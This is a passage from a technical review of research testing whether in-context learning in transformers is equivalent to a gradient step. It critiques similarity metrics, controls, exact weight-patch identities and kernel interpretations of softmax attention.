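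The last row looks the most impressive partly because ICL was right most of the time anyway. On SST-2, the smaller model with examples in its prompt correctly classified 92.7% of all reviews and 91.8% of those that fine-tuning had corrected. The overlap was more informative on SST-5, where ICL was right on 66.7% of the reviews that fine-tuning had corrected, compared with 45.0% of all reviews. The measure also ignores the many cases that ICL corrected and fine-tuning didn't. Averaged over the six datasets, examples in the prompt raised the smaller model's accuracy by 20 percentage points, while fine-tuning raised it by 9.

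Dai and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each model and dataset from at least 36 values, and the chosen rates ranged from 0.00016 to 0.2. They selected for accuracy rather than similarity, so the search didn't directly inflate the similarity scores. But "fine-tuning" refers to steps of very different sizes in different columns of their results.

They also built a new kind of attention modelled on momentum, a technique that adds a running average of past gradients to each step. Their version adds a running average of past values to the attention output. In language models with 350 million parameters, it lowered validation perplexity from 15.14 to 15.02 and raised average accuracy with examples in the prompt from 51.9% to 54.7%. They count this as support for their theory, but it is indirect at best, because the change also makes the model favour recent tokens, which they note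 earlier work had found helpful for language modelling.

### Normalization and the untrained control

Deutch and colleagues repeated the test on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found two problems with the scores. One is that scaling the outputs before subtracting makes unrelated updates appear similar. The earlier example, in which unrelated updates score 1/4, assumes that each update doubles the length of the output.

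More generally, let $c$ be the factor by which either update lengthens the zero-shot output $z$. Up to a common factor, the two scaled updates then share the term $-(c-1)z$, which has squared length $(c-1)^2\lVert z\rVert^2$, while each whole update has squared length $2c(c-1)\lVert z\rVert^2$. Dividing gives a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{c-1}{2c} .$$

At $c = 1.6$, where each update is about 1.25 times as long as $z$, the artificial similarity is 0.19, roughly the average that Dai and colleagues report for the same model. This match may well be a coincidence, since the real updates could have other sizes. If either update were very small, the artificial similarity would nearly vanish.

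The random baseline of Dai and colleagues didn't reveal the problem. They describe comparing the ICL updates with randomly generated *updates*, which presumably didn't go through the scaling and so had no multiple of $-z$ added to them.

Deutch and colleagues got an average SimAOU of 0.187 with the scaling left in, almost exactly reproducing the original result, and 0.102 without it. They also revised SimAM to compare changes in the attention scores, because the scores a model already had before seeing any examples can dominate the original measure. This lowered the average from 0.435 to 0.267.

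The other problem was the random-vector baseline. The table compares the trained model with the two stricter controls discussed earlier, using the corrected measures. The averages are over five datasets, which don't include AGNews.

| Corrected measure | Network | SST-2 | SST-5 | MR | Subj | CB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | Trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
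| | Only embeddings and normalizations trained | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| | Untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Attention scores | Trained | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| | Only embeddings and normalizations trained | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| | Untrained | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

Pretraining made no difference to the average similarity for attention outputs, so the similarity of 0.09 does not come from a learning algorithm that the model acquired from text.

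The trained model did better on attention scores, an exception that Deutch and colleagues omit when they summarize their result as untrained models scoring at least as well. On this measure, the trained model's updates were closer to fine-tuning than either baseline's on three of the five datasets. Most of its lead over the untrained network comes from SST-5. On the other four datasets, the trained model averages 0.20 and the untrained one 0.18. Training may have a real effect here, but five small datasets and one model aren't enough to establish it.

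### Layer causality

Deutch and colleagues also point out that ordinary fine-tuning could never match ICL closely because it lacks a property of ICL they call *layer causality*. When examples are in the prompt, the output of layer 5 depends only on the layers before it. In fine-tuning, the weight change in layer 5 comes from a gradient backpropagated from the final prediction through every later layer. To imitate that change during ICL, the computation in layer 5 would have to predict the derivatives of layers that haven't run yet.

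Their alternative, layer-causal gradient descent, trains each layer on a prediction of its own:

1. Compute the layer's attention output at one token, treating the vectors that enter the layer as constants.
2. Apply the model's final layer normalization and unembedding to this output, as though there were no further layers. This gives a prediction of the next token.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss of that prediction, and use its gradient to update this layer only.
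4. Do the same in all the layers, then move on to the next token.

The average similarity to ICL rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention scores. Both measures rose on every dataset except AGNews, where they fell.

Layer causality may not be why the layer-causal method scored higher. Its gradients were much larger than the ordinary ones, and Deutch and colleagues, who used the same hyperparameters for both methods, couldn't rule out that larger updates score higher for unrelated reasons. The layer-causal method also doesn't closely approximate ordinary gradient descent, since the updates from the two have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.2 on most datasets.

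The control is also incomplete, because Deutch and colleagues compare the layer-causal scores with those of untrained networks updated by ordinary gradient descent. If layer-causal training also raised an untrained network's score, the improvement would again reflect the architecture and the metric.

These scores are low even at face value. With a cosine of 0.17, the best rescaling of the fine-tuning update still differs from the ICL update by 98.5% of the ICL update's length. With a cosine of 0.34, the difference is 94%.

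### Order sensitivity in LLaMA-7B

Shen and colleagues compared the outputs of in-context learning (ICL) and gradient descent, rather than their internal updates, mostly in LLaMA-7B. They first argue that equivalent methods must respond in the same way when the examples are reordered, but order affects ICL and not gradient descent on the whole set.

To measure sensitivity to example order, they put eight AGNews examples in ten different orders and recorded how much the probability of each vocabulary item varied. The probabilities varied much more with in-context learning than with any of the fine-tuned models, including those trained with small batches by stochastic gradient descent or Adam, where order also matters. They found the same in Qwen-7B and GPT-J, and when they fine-tuned only part of the model.

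Deutch and colleagues reply that the discrepancy disappears if one applies gradient descent to one example at a time, as Dai and colleagues did. This weakens the argument, but the claim is too strong, since two methods can both depend on order without doing so in the same way or by the same amount. In the small regression example with $x = (1, 2)$ and $y = (2, 3)$, we start from a slope of zero and take one step on each example in turn, using half the squared error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the slope ends at 0.72 in one order and 0.74 in the other. With a learning rate of 0.4, it ends at 1.92 or 2.24. The gap grows with the square of the learning rate, so gradient descent's sensitivity to order depends on the step size one assumes.

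Shen and colleagues trained for up to 200 passes over the examples, measured every 20 passes, and found that sensitivity to order fell as training went on. Dai and colleagues propose a version with a single pass, which is probably where order matters most. Shen and colleagues' measurements are therefore stronger evidence against fine-tuning to convergence as a model of ICL than against a single pass.

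### Comparing the predicted tokens

To compare outputs more closely, Shen and colleagues used one to eight examples from AGNews, CB, SST-2 and RTE (another test of whether one statement follows from another). They fine-tuned on the same examples at four learning rates, computing the loss only on the label, and then measured the overlap between the two models' ten most probable next tokens.

In-context learning (ICL) and fine-tuning consistently overlapped less than two ICL runs with the same examples in different orders, which set the ceiling for this comparison. The mismatch is therefore larger than sensitivity to example order would explain. It didn't shrink noticeably with size across four models from GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) to LLaMA-7B.

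Token overlap gives every one of the ten tokens the same weight, which can exaggerate a difference. Two models that both give "Sports" a probability of 99.9% could still share only one token out of ten, because the other nine are nearly irrelevant. Shen and colleagues add a second measure that takes probabilities into account. If $O$ is the set of shared tokens, $K = 10$, and $p$ and $p'$ are the two models' probabilities, it is

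$$\frac{\sum_{t\in O} p(t)\,p'(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t\in O} p(t)^2\;\sum_{t\in O} p'(t)^2\;(K - |O|)}} ,$$

with the last factor replaced by 1 when all ten tokens match.

This measure doesn't solve the problem. In the "Sports" example it gives $1/\sqrt{9}$, or 0.33, although the predictions are practically identical. The score can reach 1 with either nine or ten shared tokens, but with eight it can reach at most 0.71. The KL divergence between the two distributions would be a better measure.

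Shen and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with each other, varying the learning rate and the length of training. Most pairs had little overlap, except early in training. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't give a single prediction to compare with ICL. The negative result applies to the settings they tried, and a setting in which fine-tuning matched ICL on every dataset would have been evidence for the hypothesis.

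Accuracy is a simpler reason for doubt. LLaMA-7B scored between 36% and 49% on the four datasets after fine-tuning on eight examples, and it needed 512 to reach 65% to 75%, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to ICL with far fewer examples. They suggest that in ICL the model recognizes the task from the prompt and then relies on what it learned in pretraining. With a single example, a different fine-tuning setting nearly matched ICL's accuracy on each dataset, but the output distributions still differed.

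### Weights

LLaMA-7B's key and query matrices are far from the 99.99% zeros that the construction requires, but this excludes only the literal construction, since a change of coordinates would fill in the zeros. Shen and colleagues also observe that GPT-J's weights kept changing between 310,000 and 380,000 steps of pretraining while its ICL accuracy stayed about the same. They infer that no single setting of the weights can account for ICL. This observation also excludes only the literal construction, because many different weights compute the same function and the gradient-step identity doesn't require a model to keep the same ones.

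### What the mismatch leaves open

Most of this evidence concerns fine-tuning the transformer, whereas the gradient step in the identity changes a small linear map. The layer already contains everything needed to compute that map's gradient, so layer causality holds automatically. Nobody has shown that the two kinds of step should resemble each other in a language model.

The low scores don't refute the identity as an account of some attention layers, and high scores wouldn't have confirmed it. These tests instead address Dai and colleagues' hypothesis that ICL resembles fine-tuning of the model itself, and the evidence for that hypothesis is now weak.

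Shen and colleagues tried to test the other version by fine-tuning only the value matrix, where von Oswald and colleagues place the implicit linear model. They did this in a single layer, chosen from either the last four layers or the middle of the network. The gap between fine-tuning and ICL remained about the same. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that searching all possible sub-models is computationally infeasible. Their loss was still the cross-entropy of the label, so even the right matrix would have received a different gradient from the one in the theory.

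The looser correspondence that Deutch and colleagues leave open is also possible. If only a few layers take gradient steps, an average over all layers would mostly measure the layers that do something else. A more direct test would be to identify the directions in the residual stream that carry the inputs and labels, then compute $\Delta W x_q$ for a particular head and compare it with what that head actually adds.

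### Tests on newer models

All the models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, but the idea is still in use. For example, *Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) uses Dai and colleagues' equivalence between linear attention and a gradient step as a lemma in its theory.

*IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) revisited the question using Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with one to four billion parameters. The researchers, two of whom had worked on the LLaMA-7B experiments, fine-tuned each model to convergence on the examples and compared its attention outputs with those of the original model under ICL. The outputs were fairly similar in the first and last layers but poorly aligned in the middle ones.

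The comparison used raw outputs, without subtracting the zero-shot output. This normally makes two models look more alike. For example, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that activations before and after fine-tuning kept a cosine similarity above 0.96 throughout training. A low similarity between raw outputs is therefore less likely than a high one to be an artifact of the method. The comparison still concerns fine-tuning to convergence, not a single gradient step.

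Mishra and colleagues then trained the models to reproduce their own ICL attention outputs without any examples in the prompt. With four examples from SST-2, Qwen3-4B scored 85.4% under ICL and 65.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Training on the ICL activations gave 82.7%, though the correct labels were never the training target. So a change in the weights can reproduce much of the examples' effect. *Learning without training* (2025) derives such changes exactly for some transformer blocks, but ordinary gradient descent on the labels doesn't seem to produce the same change.

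The weight changes from the two kinds of training were almost perpendicular. Mishra and colleagues measured this as the overlap between the subspaces that the changes span, on a scale from 0 to 1. Near-zero overlap is also what chance would give, since two random 8-dimensional subspaces of a 2,048-dimensional space have an expected overlap of $8/2048$, or 0.4%. If two ordinary fine-tuning runs with different random seeds were also nearly perpendicular, we could learn little about ICL from this result. The experiment also changed only the query, key and output matrices, so it doesn't cover the value matrix, where the implicit linear model is supposed to be.

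*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) measured how examples in the prompt change the last token's hidden state in 18 models. It averaged the change over 40 queries to find the part that all queries share, then subtracted this part while leaving the examples in the prompt. This removed all of the examples' benefit in the two groups of behaviours where they had helped. The result fits a fixed offset, but it also fits a gradient step if the query vectors have a large part in common, because the step's effect $\Delta W x_q$ would then have a large common part too, even though it depends on the query.

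The most favourable recent result concerns reinforcement learning. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* put eight of a model's own answers in the prompt, each with a score, and compared the resulting changes in each answer's probability with those produced by one step of REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes high-scoring answers more likely. The cosine similarity between the two sets of changes was above 0.45 for Llama 3, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 models on reading comprehension and mathematics problems.

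Some of that similarity could come from a shift shared by all eight answers, because both procedures expose the model to the same answers and may make all of them more likely whatever their scores. Two otherwise unrelated lists of changes, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. Subtracting each list's mean before computing the similarity would remove this effect.

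A separate control shows that the models used the scores. The rank correlation between an answer's score and its change in probability was 0.49 to 0.74 on these tasks, and dropped to about zero when the scores were shuffled. This is good evidence that higher scores made answers more likely, but any method that favours better answers would produce the same correlation, even one that doesn't follow a gradient.

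## Identities that keep the softmax, MLP and normalization

One can try to prove an identity for the full component instead of measuring the error of an identity for a simplified variant. *Learning without training*, by Dherin and colleagues at Google, does this for a whole transformer block, showing that a prompt has exactly the same effect on one query as a small change to the MLP's weights. Other papers keep the exponential in softmax attention and interpret attention as a gradient step on a model that is linear in new features.

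### A prompt as a change to one matrix

Let $A(x)$ be the attention layer's output at the query token $x$ when the rest of the prompt is missing, and $A(C, x)$ its output with the prompt $C$ in place. The MLP starts by multiplying this vector by a matrix $W$. For the block to give the same result without the prompt, we need a matrix $M$, the *patch*, such that

$$(W + M)\,A(x) = W A(C, x).$$

Subtracting $WA(x)$ from both sides leaves $MA(x) = W\delta$, where $\delta = A(C,x) - A(x)$ is what the prompt added. As long as $A(x)$ isn't zero, one solution is

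$$M = \frac{(W\delta)\,A(x)^\top}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}.$$

The rest of the MLP then receives the same input as before, so it can be arbitrarily nonlinear. The softmax is not a problem either, because $\delta$ already includes its effects.

This patch is a column times a row, so it has rank one and its output always points along $W\delta$. Of the patches that work, it has the smallest sum of squared entries, because each row of $M$ must have a certain dot product with $A(x)$, and the shortest such row is a multiple of $A(x)$.

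For example, let $W = I$, and suppose the attention output is $(1, 0)$ without the prompt and $(1, 1)$ with it. Then $\delta = (0, 1)$, and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The patched matrix turns $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 1)$, as required.

Suppose the prompt adds $(0, 1)$ to the attention output of every query. A second query with output $(0, 1)$ should end up at $(0, 2)$, but the patched matrix leaves it at $(0, 1)$, because the patch has no effect on vectors perpendicular to the first query's $(1, 0)$. For a third query with output $(2, 0)$, the patch adds $(0, 2)$, twice the right amount. So a patch made for one query can fail for another, even when the prompt affects all queries in the same way.

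### Residual connections, gates and normalization

In a real block, the attention output also reaches the next layer through the residual connection, and changing $W$ can't affect that path. Dherin and colleagues therefore also add $\delta$ to the MLP's last bias. With both changes in every layer, the identity holds for a whole stack of blocks. They checked it on a 10-layer transformer with layer normalization, trained on linear regression. Replacing the prompt with these changes altered the layer outputs by only about $10^{-6}$.

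*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every position in the prompt and to blocks that normalize in the same places as standard transformers. The patch is $W(g - f)f^\top / \lVert f \rVert^2$, where $f$ is the MLP's full input without the prompt and $g$ is its input with the prompt. The formulas closely matched the output of every block in a 5-layer regression transformer at different stages of training.

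Gemma and Llama models have no biases, so $\delta$ has to go somewhere else. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, worked out where. A Gemma block normalizes the MLP's input, multiplies it by two matrices and combines the results in a gated MLP. It then normalizes the output with RMSNorm and multiplies each entry by the matching entry of a trained vector $m$. The replacement for the prompt has two parts:

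1. Both input matrices get a rank-one patch that makes up for the change in the normalized input. The MLP's normalized output $h$ is then the same as with the prompt.
2. Each entry of $m$ changes by $\delta_i / h_i$, so that the block adds the missing $\delta$.

The table gives the equivalent changes for several designs.

| Block | Change that replaces the prompt | Must not be zero |
|---|---|---|
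| MLP with biases | Rank-one patch to the first matrix; $\delta$ added to the last bias | The MLP's input without the prompt |
| Llama, Falcon | Rank-one patches to the input matrices and the output matrix | The MLP's input without the prompt; its hidden activations |
| Gemma | Rank-one patches to both input matrices; new output scale $m$ | The MLP's input without the prompt; every entry of its normalized output |
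| GPT-J (attention and MLP side by side) | Patch to the MLP's output weights only | The MLP's hidden activations |

An exact patch doesn't always exist. Suppose a block ends in RMSNorm and every entry of $m$ is fixed at 1. Every MLP output then has the same length, which is 2 for vectors with four entries. Changing the MLP can then move its output by at most 4, which isn't enough to offset a prompt that shifts the residual stream by 5. Goldwaser and colleagues prove this limit in general, but say that no real-world architecture has this design.

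They tested the patches on Gemma 3 and Falcon-7B. One prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot, and others included an image. For every new token they computed new patches, which also had to replace the tokens generated so far. They then compared the patched model's most probable next token with the original model's.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the patched Gemma model always chose the same token as the original. In bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format, it agreed on 87.5% of tokens. Dividing by a small $h_i$ causes the mismatches. If $\delta_i = 0.5$ and $h_i = 0.001$, the scale has to change by 500. If rounding then turns $h_i$ into 0.0012 in the patched run, the block adds 0.6 instead of 0.5. A more stable version, which puts most of the change into the MLP's output matrix, restored agreement to 100%. Falcon, which has no normalization after its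 MLP, matched every token in both formats.

### Why the match says little about the model

These identities are exact for full models, but like Golden's frozen maps, they are exact by construction. A perfect match therefore confirms only that the code is correct and the arithmetic is precise enough.

The proof doesn't depend on what attention does or on what the model has learned. Innocenti and Achour's formula works for any nonzero $f$ and any $g$. In their version, the patched model starts from the query token alone, even when it must reproduce the output at another position, so the patch also has to make up for the difference between the two tokens. The vector $g$ could come from a different prompt or from an unrelated model of the same width. Dherin and colleagues note that their results also hold at initialization and when a recurrent network replaces attention.

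GPT-J is an especially clear case because its MLPs run in parallel with attention and don't receive the attention output of their own block. The theorem still describes that block's attention as a change to the MLP's weights.

The patch also can't be used to predict anything, because computing $\delta$ requires running the model with the prompt first. It isn't unique either. In the worked example, the matrix with rows $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 5)$ also turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$, but it gives a very different result for the second query. Choosing the smallest patch is a sensible convention, but nothing in the model singles it out. The patch's location is also a choice. Goldwaser and colleagues point out that patches to the final layer alone could in theory replace the whole prompt, although this was numerically unstable when they tried it. They also say that being able to compress a prompt into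 weights doesn't mean the transformer runs such a learning algorithm.

Therefore, only tests that can fail are informative. One such test is whether a single patch works for many queries. Another is whether the patches change from token to token as a known learning rule predicts.

### One patch for many queries

A fixed patch $M$ works for every query exactly when $WA(C, x)$ is a linear function of $A(x)$, which connects the patches to the near-linear regime.

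Take linear attention, and suppose that the query's own value always has weight 1. Then $A(x) = W_V x$ and $\delta = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top W_Q x$. If $W_V$ is invertible, the single patch

$$M = W \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big) W_Q W_V^{-1}$$

is exact for all queries. Its rank can be as high as the number of tokens in the prompt, so a reusable patch generally isn't rank one.

With softmax attention, $\delta$ depends on the query through exponentials, so usually no fixed patch is exact. In the near-linear regime, $\delta$ is roughly a constant plus a linear function of the query. A matrix can supply the linear part, but the constant needs a bias, as it does for the prompt that adds $(0, 1)$ to everything. The error that remains on new queries after fitting the best fixed patch and bias therefore shows how far attention is from linear on that prompt, and is a real deviation, unlike the output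 error of an exact patch.

Dherin and colleagues tried this on a single transformer block trained on linear regression. For a fixed prompt, they took $K$ queries, computed an exact patch for each, and chose the one matrix $M$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert M A(x_k) - W\delta_k \rVert^2 .$$

If there are too few queries, this fit, like other linear fits, can be perfect whatever effect the prompt has. In the two-dimensional example, the matrix with rows $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ correctly adds $(0, 1)$ to both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, but it adds $(0, 2)$ to $(1, 1)$.

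They therefore tested each fit on 100 new queries, with $K$ between 1 and 100. As $K$ grew, the gap between the fitted and the new queries narrowed, and the patched block became nearly as accurate as the original block with its prompt. This is evidence that one patch can work for many queries, but a fixed matrix suits regression much better than it suits tasks that require looking something up.

Goldwaser and colleagues warn that a patch made for one token doesn't work well when reused to generate many tokens, because the new tokens change the attention outputs. They say *Transmuting Prompts into Weights* (Mazzawi and colleagues, 2025) combines many single-token patches into a reusable "thought patch" and successfully absorbs complex prompts. They give no accuracy figures for this method, and three of the four researchers on their paper also worked on the Mazzawi paper.

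Another option is to modify the attention layer itself. *Learning without training* describes a 2024 proof by Chen and colleagues that even linear attention can't store a prompt exactly in its existing weights. To get around this, they added new bias terms to the attention layers to hold the prompt's contribution.

### Whether successive patches follow a learning rule

Adding the prompt's tokens one at a time gives a sequence of patched matrices $W_1, W_2, \dots$ for the same query. Dherin and colleagues write each change as a gradient step,

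$$W_{i+1} = W_i - \frac{1}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}\,\nabla L_i(W_i),$$

where the loss $L_i$ is a linear function of $W$ that depends on how much token $i+1$ changes the attention output. As they acknowledge, one can write any sequence of matrices like this. Suppose the attention output goes from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 5)$ after one token and to $(1, 1)$ after the next. The second step undoes most of the first, and both still count as gradient descent, because each has a loss made to fit it.

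Even for one prompt and one query, the sequence isn't unique. Dherin and colleagues give an alternative that removes tokens from the front of the prompt and patches the matrix after each removal. Suppose two tokens together give $(1, 1)$ and the second token alone gives $(1, 0.5)$. With $W = I$, the two procedures end at

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

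Both turn $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 1)$, so the block's output can't show which "learning process" took place.

A meaningful test needs a loss chosen in advance. For linear attention with hand-picked weights, Dherin and colleagues show that the patch gives the same prediction as one gradient step on the squared error, in line with the identity of von Oswald and colleagues. The patch for a single query contains only the part of the step that lies along that query. If the full step is $(3, 4)$ and the query points along the first axis, the patch is $(3, 0)$. In this special case, a reusable patch fitted to queries in every direction equals the full gradient step.

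They compared the patches in a trained transformer with ordinary fine-tuning of its MLP on the same regression examples. Test loss fell similarly under both, and they describe the two kinds of weight update as "highly aligned". This is better evidence than the algebra because the result could have come out differently. The comparison still needs the controls that mattered so much in the fine-tuning comparisons on GPT models, such as an untrained network or prompts with shuffled labels.

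Another experiment used a recurrent network, which reads the prompt one token at a time, in place of attention. Each new token changed the patch less and less with attention, but the changes never settled with the recurrent network. Dherin and colleagues offer this as a reason why such networks are worse at in-context learning.

The attention result has a simpler explanation. Softmax attention outputs a weighted average, and adding one more vector to an average of $n$ typically changes it by about $1/n$, whether or not the layer has learned anything. Shrinking changes are therefore not a sign of gradient descent. Linear attention that takes a gradient step on the summed loss would even fail this test, since every example adds a term of about the same size.

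### Softmax attention as a kernel

A *kernel* is a function of two vectors that equals the dot product of their features, $\phi(a) \cdot \phi(b)$, for some feature map $\phi$. The exponential of a dot product is a kernel. For single numbers,

$$e^{ab} = 1 + ab + \frac{a^2b^2}{2} + \dots = \phi(a)\cdot\phi(b), \qquad \phi(a) = \Big(1,\; a,\; \frac{a^2}{\sqrt 2},\; \frac{a^3}{\sqrt 6},\; \dots\Big).$$

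Before it divides by the sum, softmax attention is therefore feature-map attention with infinitely many features.

Ren and Liu, in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, use this to describe a softmax layer as one gradient step on a *dual model* $f(u) = W\phi(u)$. The examples' keys $k_i$ are the training inputs and their values $v_i$ are the targets. Leaving out the $\sqrt d$ scaling, the loss is

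$$-\frac{1}{\eta D}\sum_i v_i \cdot W\phi(k_i),$$

where $D$ is the softmax denominator and $\eta$ the learning rate. This is the loss that makes any linear attention update a gradient step, with $\phi(k_i)$ in place of $k_i$ and a division by $D$. Applied to the query's features $\phi(q)$, the step gives $\frac{1}{D}\sum_i v_i\, e^{k_i \cdot q}$, which is what the examples contribute to the softmax output. The starting weights supply the contribution of the query's own tokens.

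Ren and Liu call $D$ a constant, but their proof shows that it depends on the query. In the running example, the keys are 1 and 2. For a query of 3, the examples contribute $e^3 + e^6 \approx 423$ to the denominator, and for a query of 1 they contribute $e + e^2 \approx 10$. Ignoring the query's own token, the step is 42 times smaller for the first query than for the second. The starting weights also contain $D$, so each query has its own dual model, much as it has its own MLP patch.

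The output can be described exactly for every query by treating the numerator and the denominator as separate linear functions of $\phi(q)$ and dividing the first by the second. This description is a kernel-weighted average of the values and no longer a gradient step.

The loss is also an unusual choice. It decreases as the dot products between predictions and targets grow, so it has no minimum, and Ren and Liu point out that $W$ could grow without limit. They tried to improve attention by adding a penalty on $W$, which translates into giving the query's own tokens less weight. When they trained models with different penalty strengths, positive penalties made the result worse and negative ones sped up training, the opposite of what the theory had suggested.

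Ren and Liu fix which of the MLP's ReLU units are active based on one prompt and query, so the MLP becomes a frozen linear map like those discussed earlier. They leave out residual connections and layer normalization. Their numerical check used a single attention layer trained on linear regression, with 1,200 random features to approximate the infinite-dimensional $\phi$. After the dual model trained on 15 examples, its prediction equalled the attention output, and as with the patches, any other result would have meant a mistake.

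### Classification by kernel gradient descent

In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) ask whether a softmax layer trained on a classification task ends up taking one particular kind of gradient step. Training could have contradicted their claim.

Each prompt has its own five random unit vectors, one per class. Each input is also a unit vector, labelled with the class whose vector is closest. The model gets 100 labelled inputs and one unlabelled query $x_q$. Each token holds an input and its label $y_i$, written as a one-hot vector.

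Starting from zero weights, a classifier gives all $C$ classes the same probability, $1/C$. One gradient step on the cross-entropy loss in the feature space of a kernel $k$ then gives the class scores

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(y_i - \frac{1}{C}\Big)\, k(x_i, x_q).$$

The $1/C$ term shifts all the scores equally, so it doesn't affect the predicted probabilities. Without it, each example contributes only to its own class's score, in proportion to its similarity to the query. With $k(x, x') = x\cdot x'$, linear attention can compute these scores exactly.

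For softmax attention, they use the RBF (radial basis function) kernel, a bell curve in the distance between two points. For vectors of length one,

$$e^{-\lVert x - x'\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2} = e^{-1/\sigma^2}\, e^{x\cdot x'/\sigma^2},$$

so attention weights have the right form apart from the division by their sum. Dragutinović and colleagues put that division into the learning rate:

$$\eta(x_q) = \frac{c\, n\, e^{1/\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{x_i \cdot x_q/\sigma^2}} .$$

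The step gets smaller as more examples lie close to the query. With $\sigma^2 = 0.2$, a query perpendicular to every example gets a step $e^5 \approx 148$ times as large as a query that coincides with all of them. Ren and Liu's $D$ has the same effect, but here the effect is an explicit part of the claim.

The remaining assumptions are one layer with one head, no MLP, a starting point of zero, and input vectors of length one. Dragutinović and colleagues justify the last assumption by pointing to layer normalization. This is only partly convincing, because normalization fixes the length of the whole residual vector before the trained scale and bias are applied, not the length of the part that holds the input.

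They compared trained layers with the predicted steps on von Oswald and colleagues' measures, and on the loss, entropy and probability of the correct class for 512 individual prompts. Trained linear attention closely matched an ordinary gradient step. Trained softmax attention was very similar to the kernel step with the varying learning rate, and the two gave almost equal results on individual prompts. This match is fairly impressive because the kernel step had only two fitted numbers, the kernel width $\sigma$ and the constant $c$.

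The identity didn't hold in every run. Some softmax models learned to attend to the examples *farthest* from the query and rule out their classes. This requires weights like $-e^{-x_i\cdot x_q/\sigma^2}$, which are negative even when a point is compared with itself. No kernel has this property, so these models don't take a kernel gradient step in the same sense.

Dragutinović and colleagues also tested how much each of the two differences from linear attention matters:

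| Model | Kernel width | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | None | Fixed | Worse than full softmax |
| Softmax, width fixed at $\sigma^2 = 1$ | Not tuned | Varies with the query | The varying rate helped little |
| Kernel gradient step | Tuned | Fixed | Nearly the same accuracy as full softmax, but a higher loss |
| Full softmax | Learned | Varies with the query | Best overall |

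The kernel width accounts for most of the accuracy. The varying learning rate mainly affects confidence: the model can assign higher confidence on easy queries without being confidently wrong on hard ones. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would conclude that softmax attention takes an ordinary kernel gradient step and miss the effect of the normalization.

Calling this gradient descent is also partly a choice of words, because the same formula describes a similarity-weighted vote and the experiment can't distinguish the two. A single step from zero never uses the model's own prediction errors, since the only error it corrects is the same $1/C$ for every example. The two would differ in a second layer, where only gradient descent gives more weight to the examples that the first step got wrong.

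In a language model, one could start by checking the weights. For a single head, the exponential of the attention score is a kernel on the token vectors only if the matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Ren and Liu avoid this condition by using keys as training inputs and queries as test inputs, so the same token can have completely different representations in training and testing. A head that fails the condition could still fit their dual model, but it wouldn't compare tokens by similarity in the way the classification result requires.
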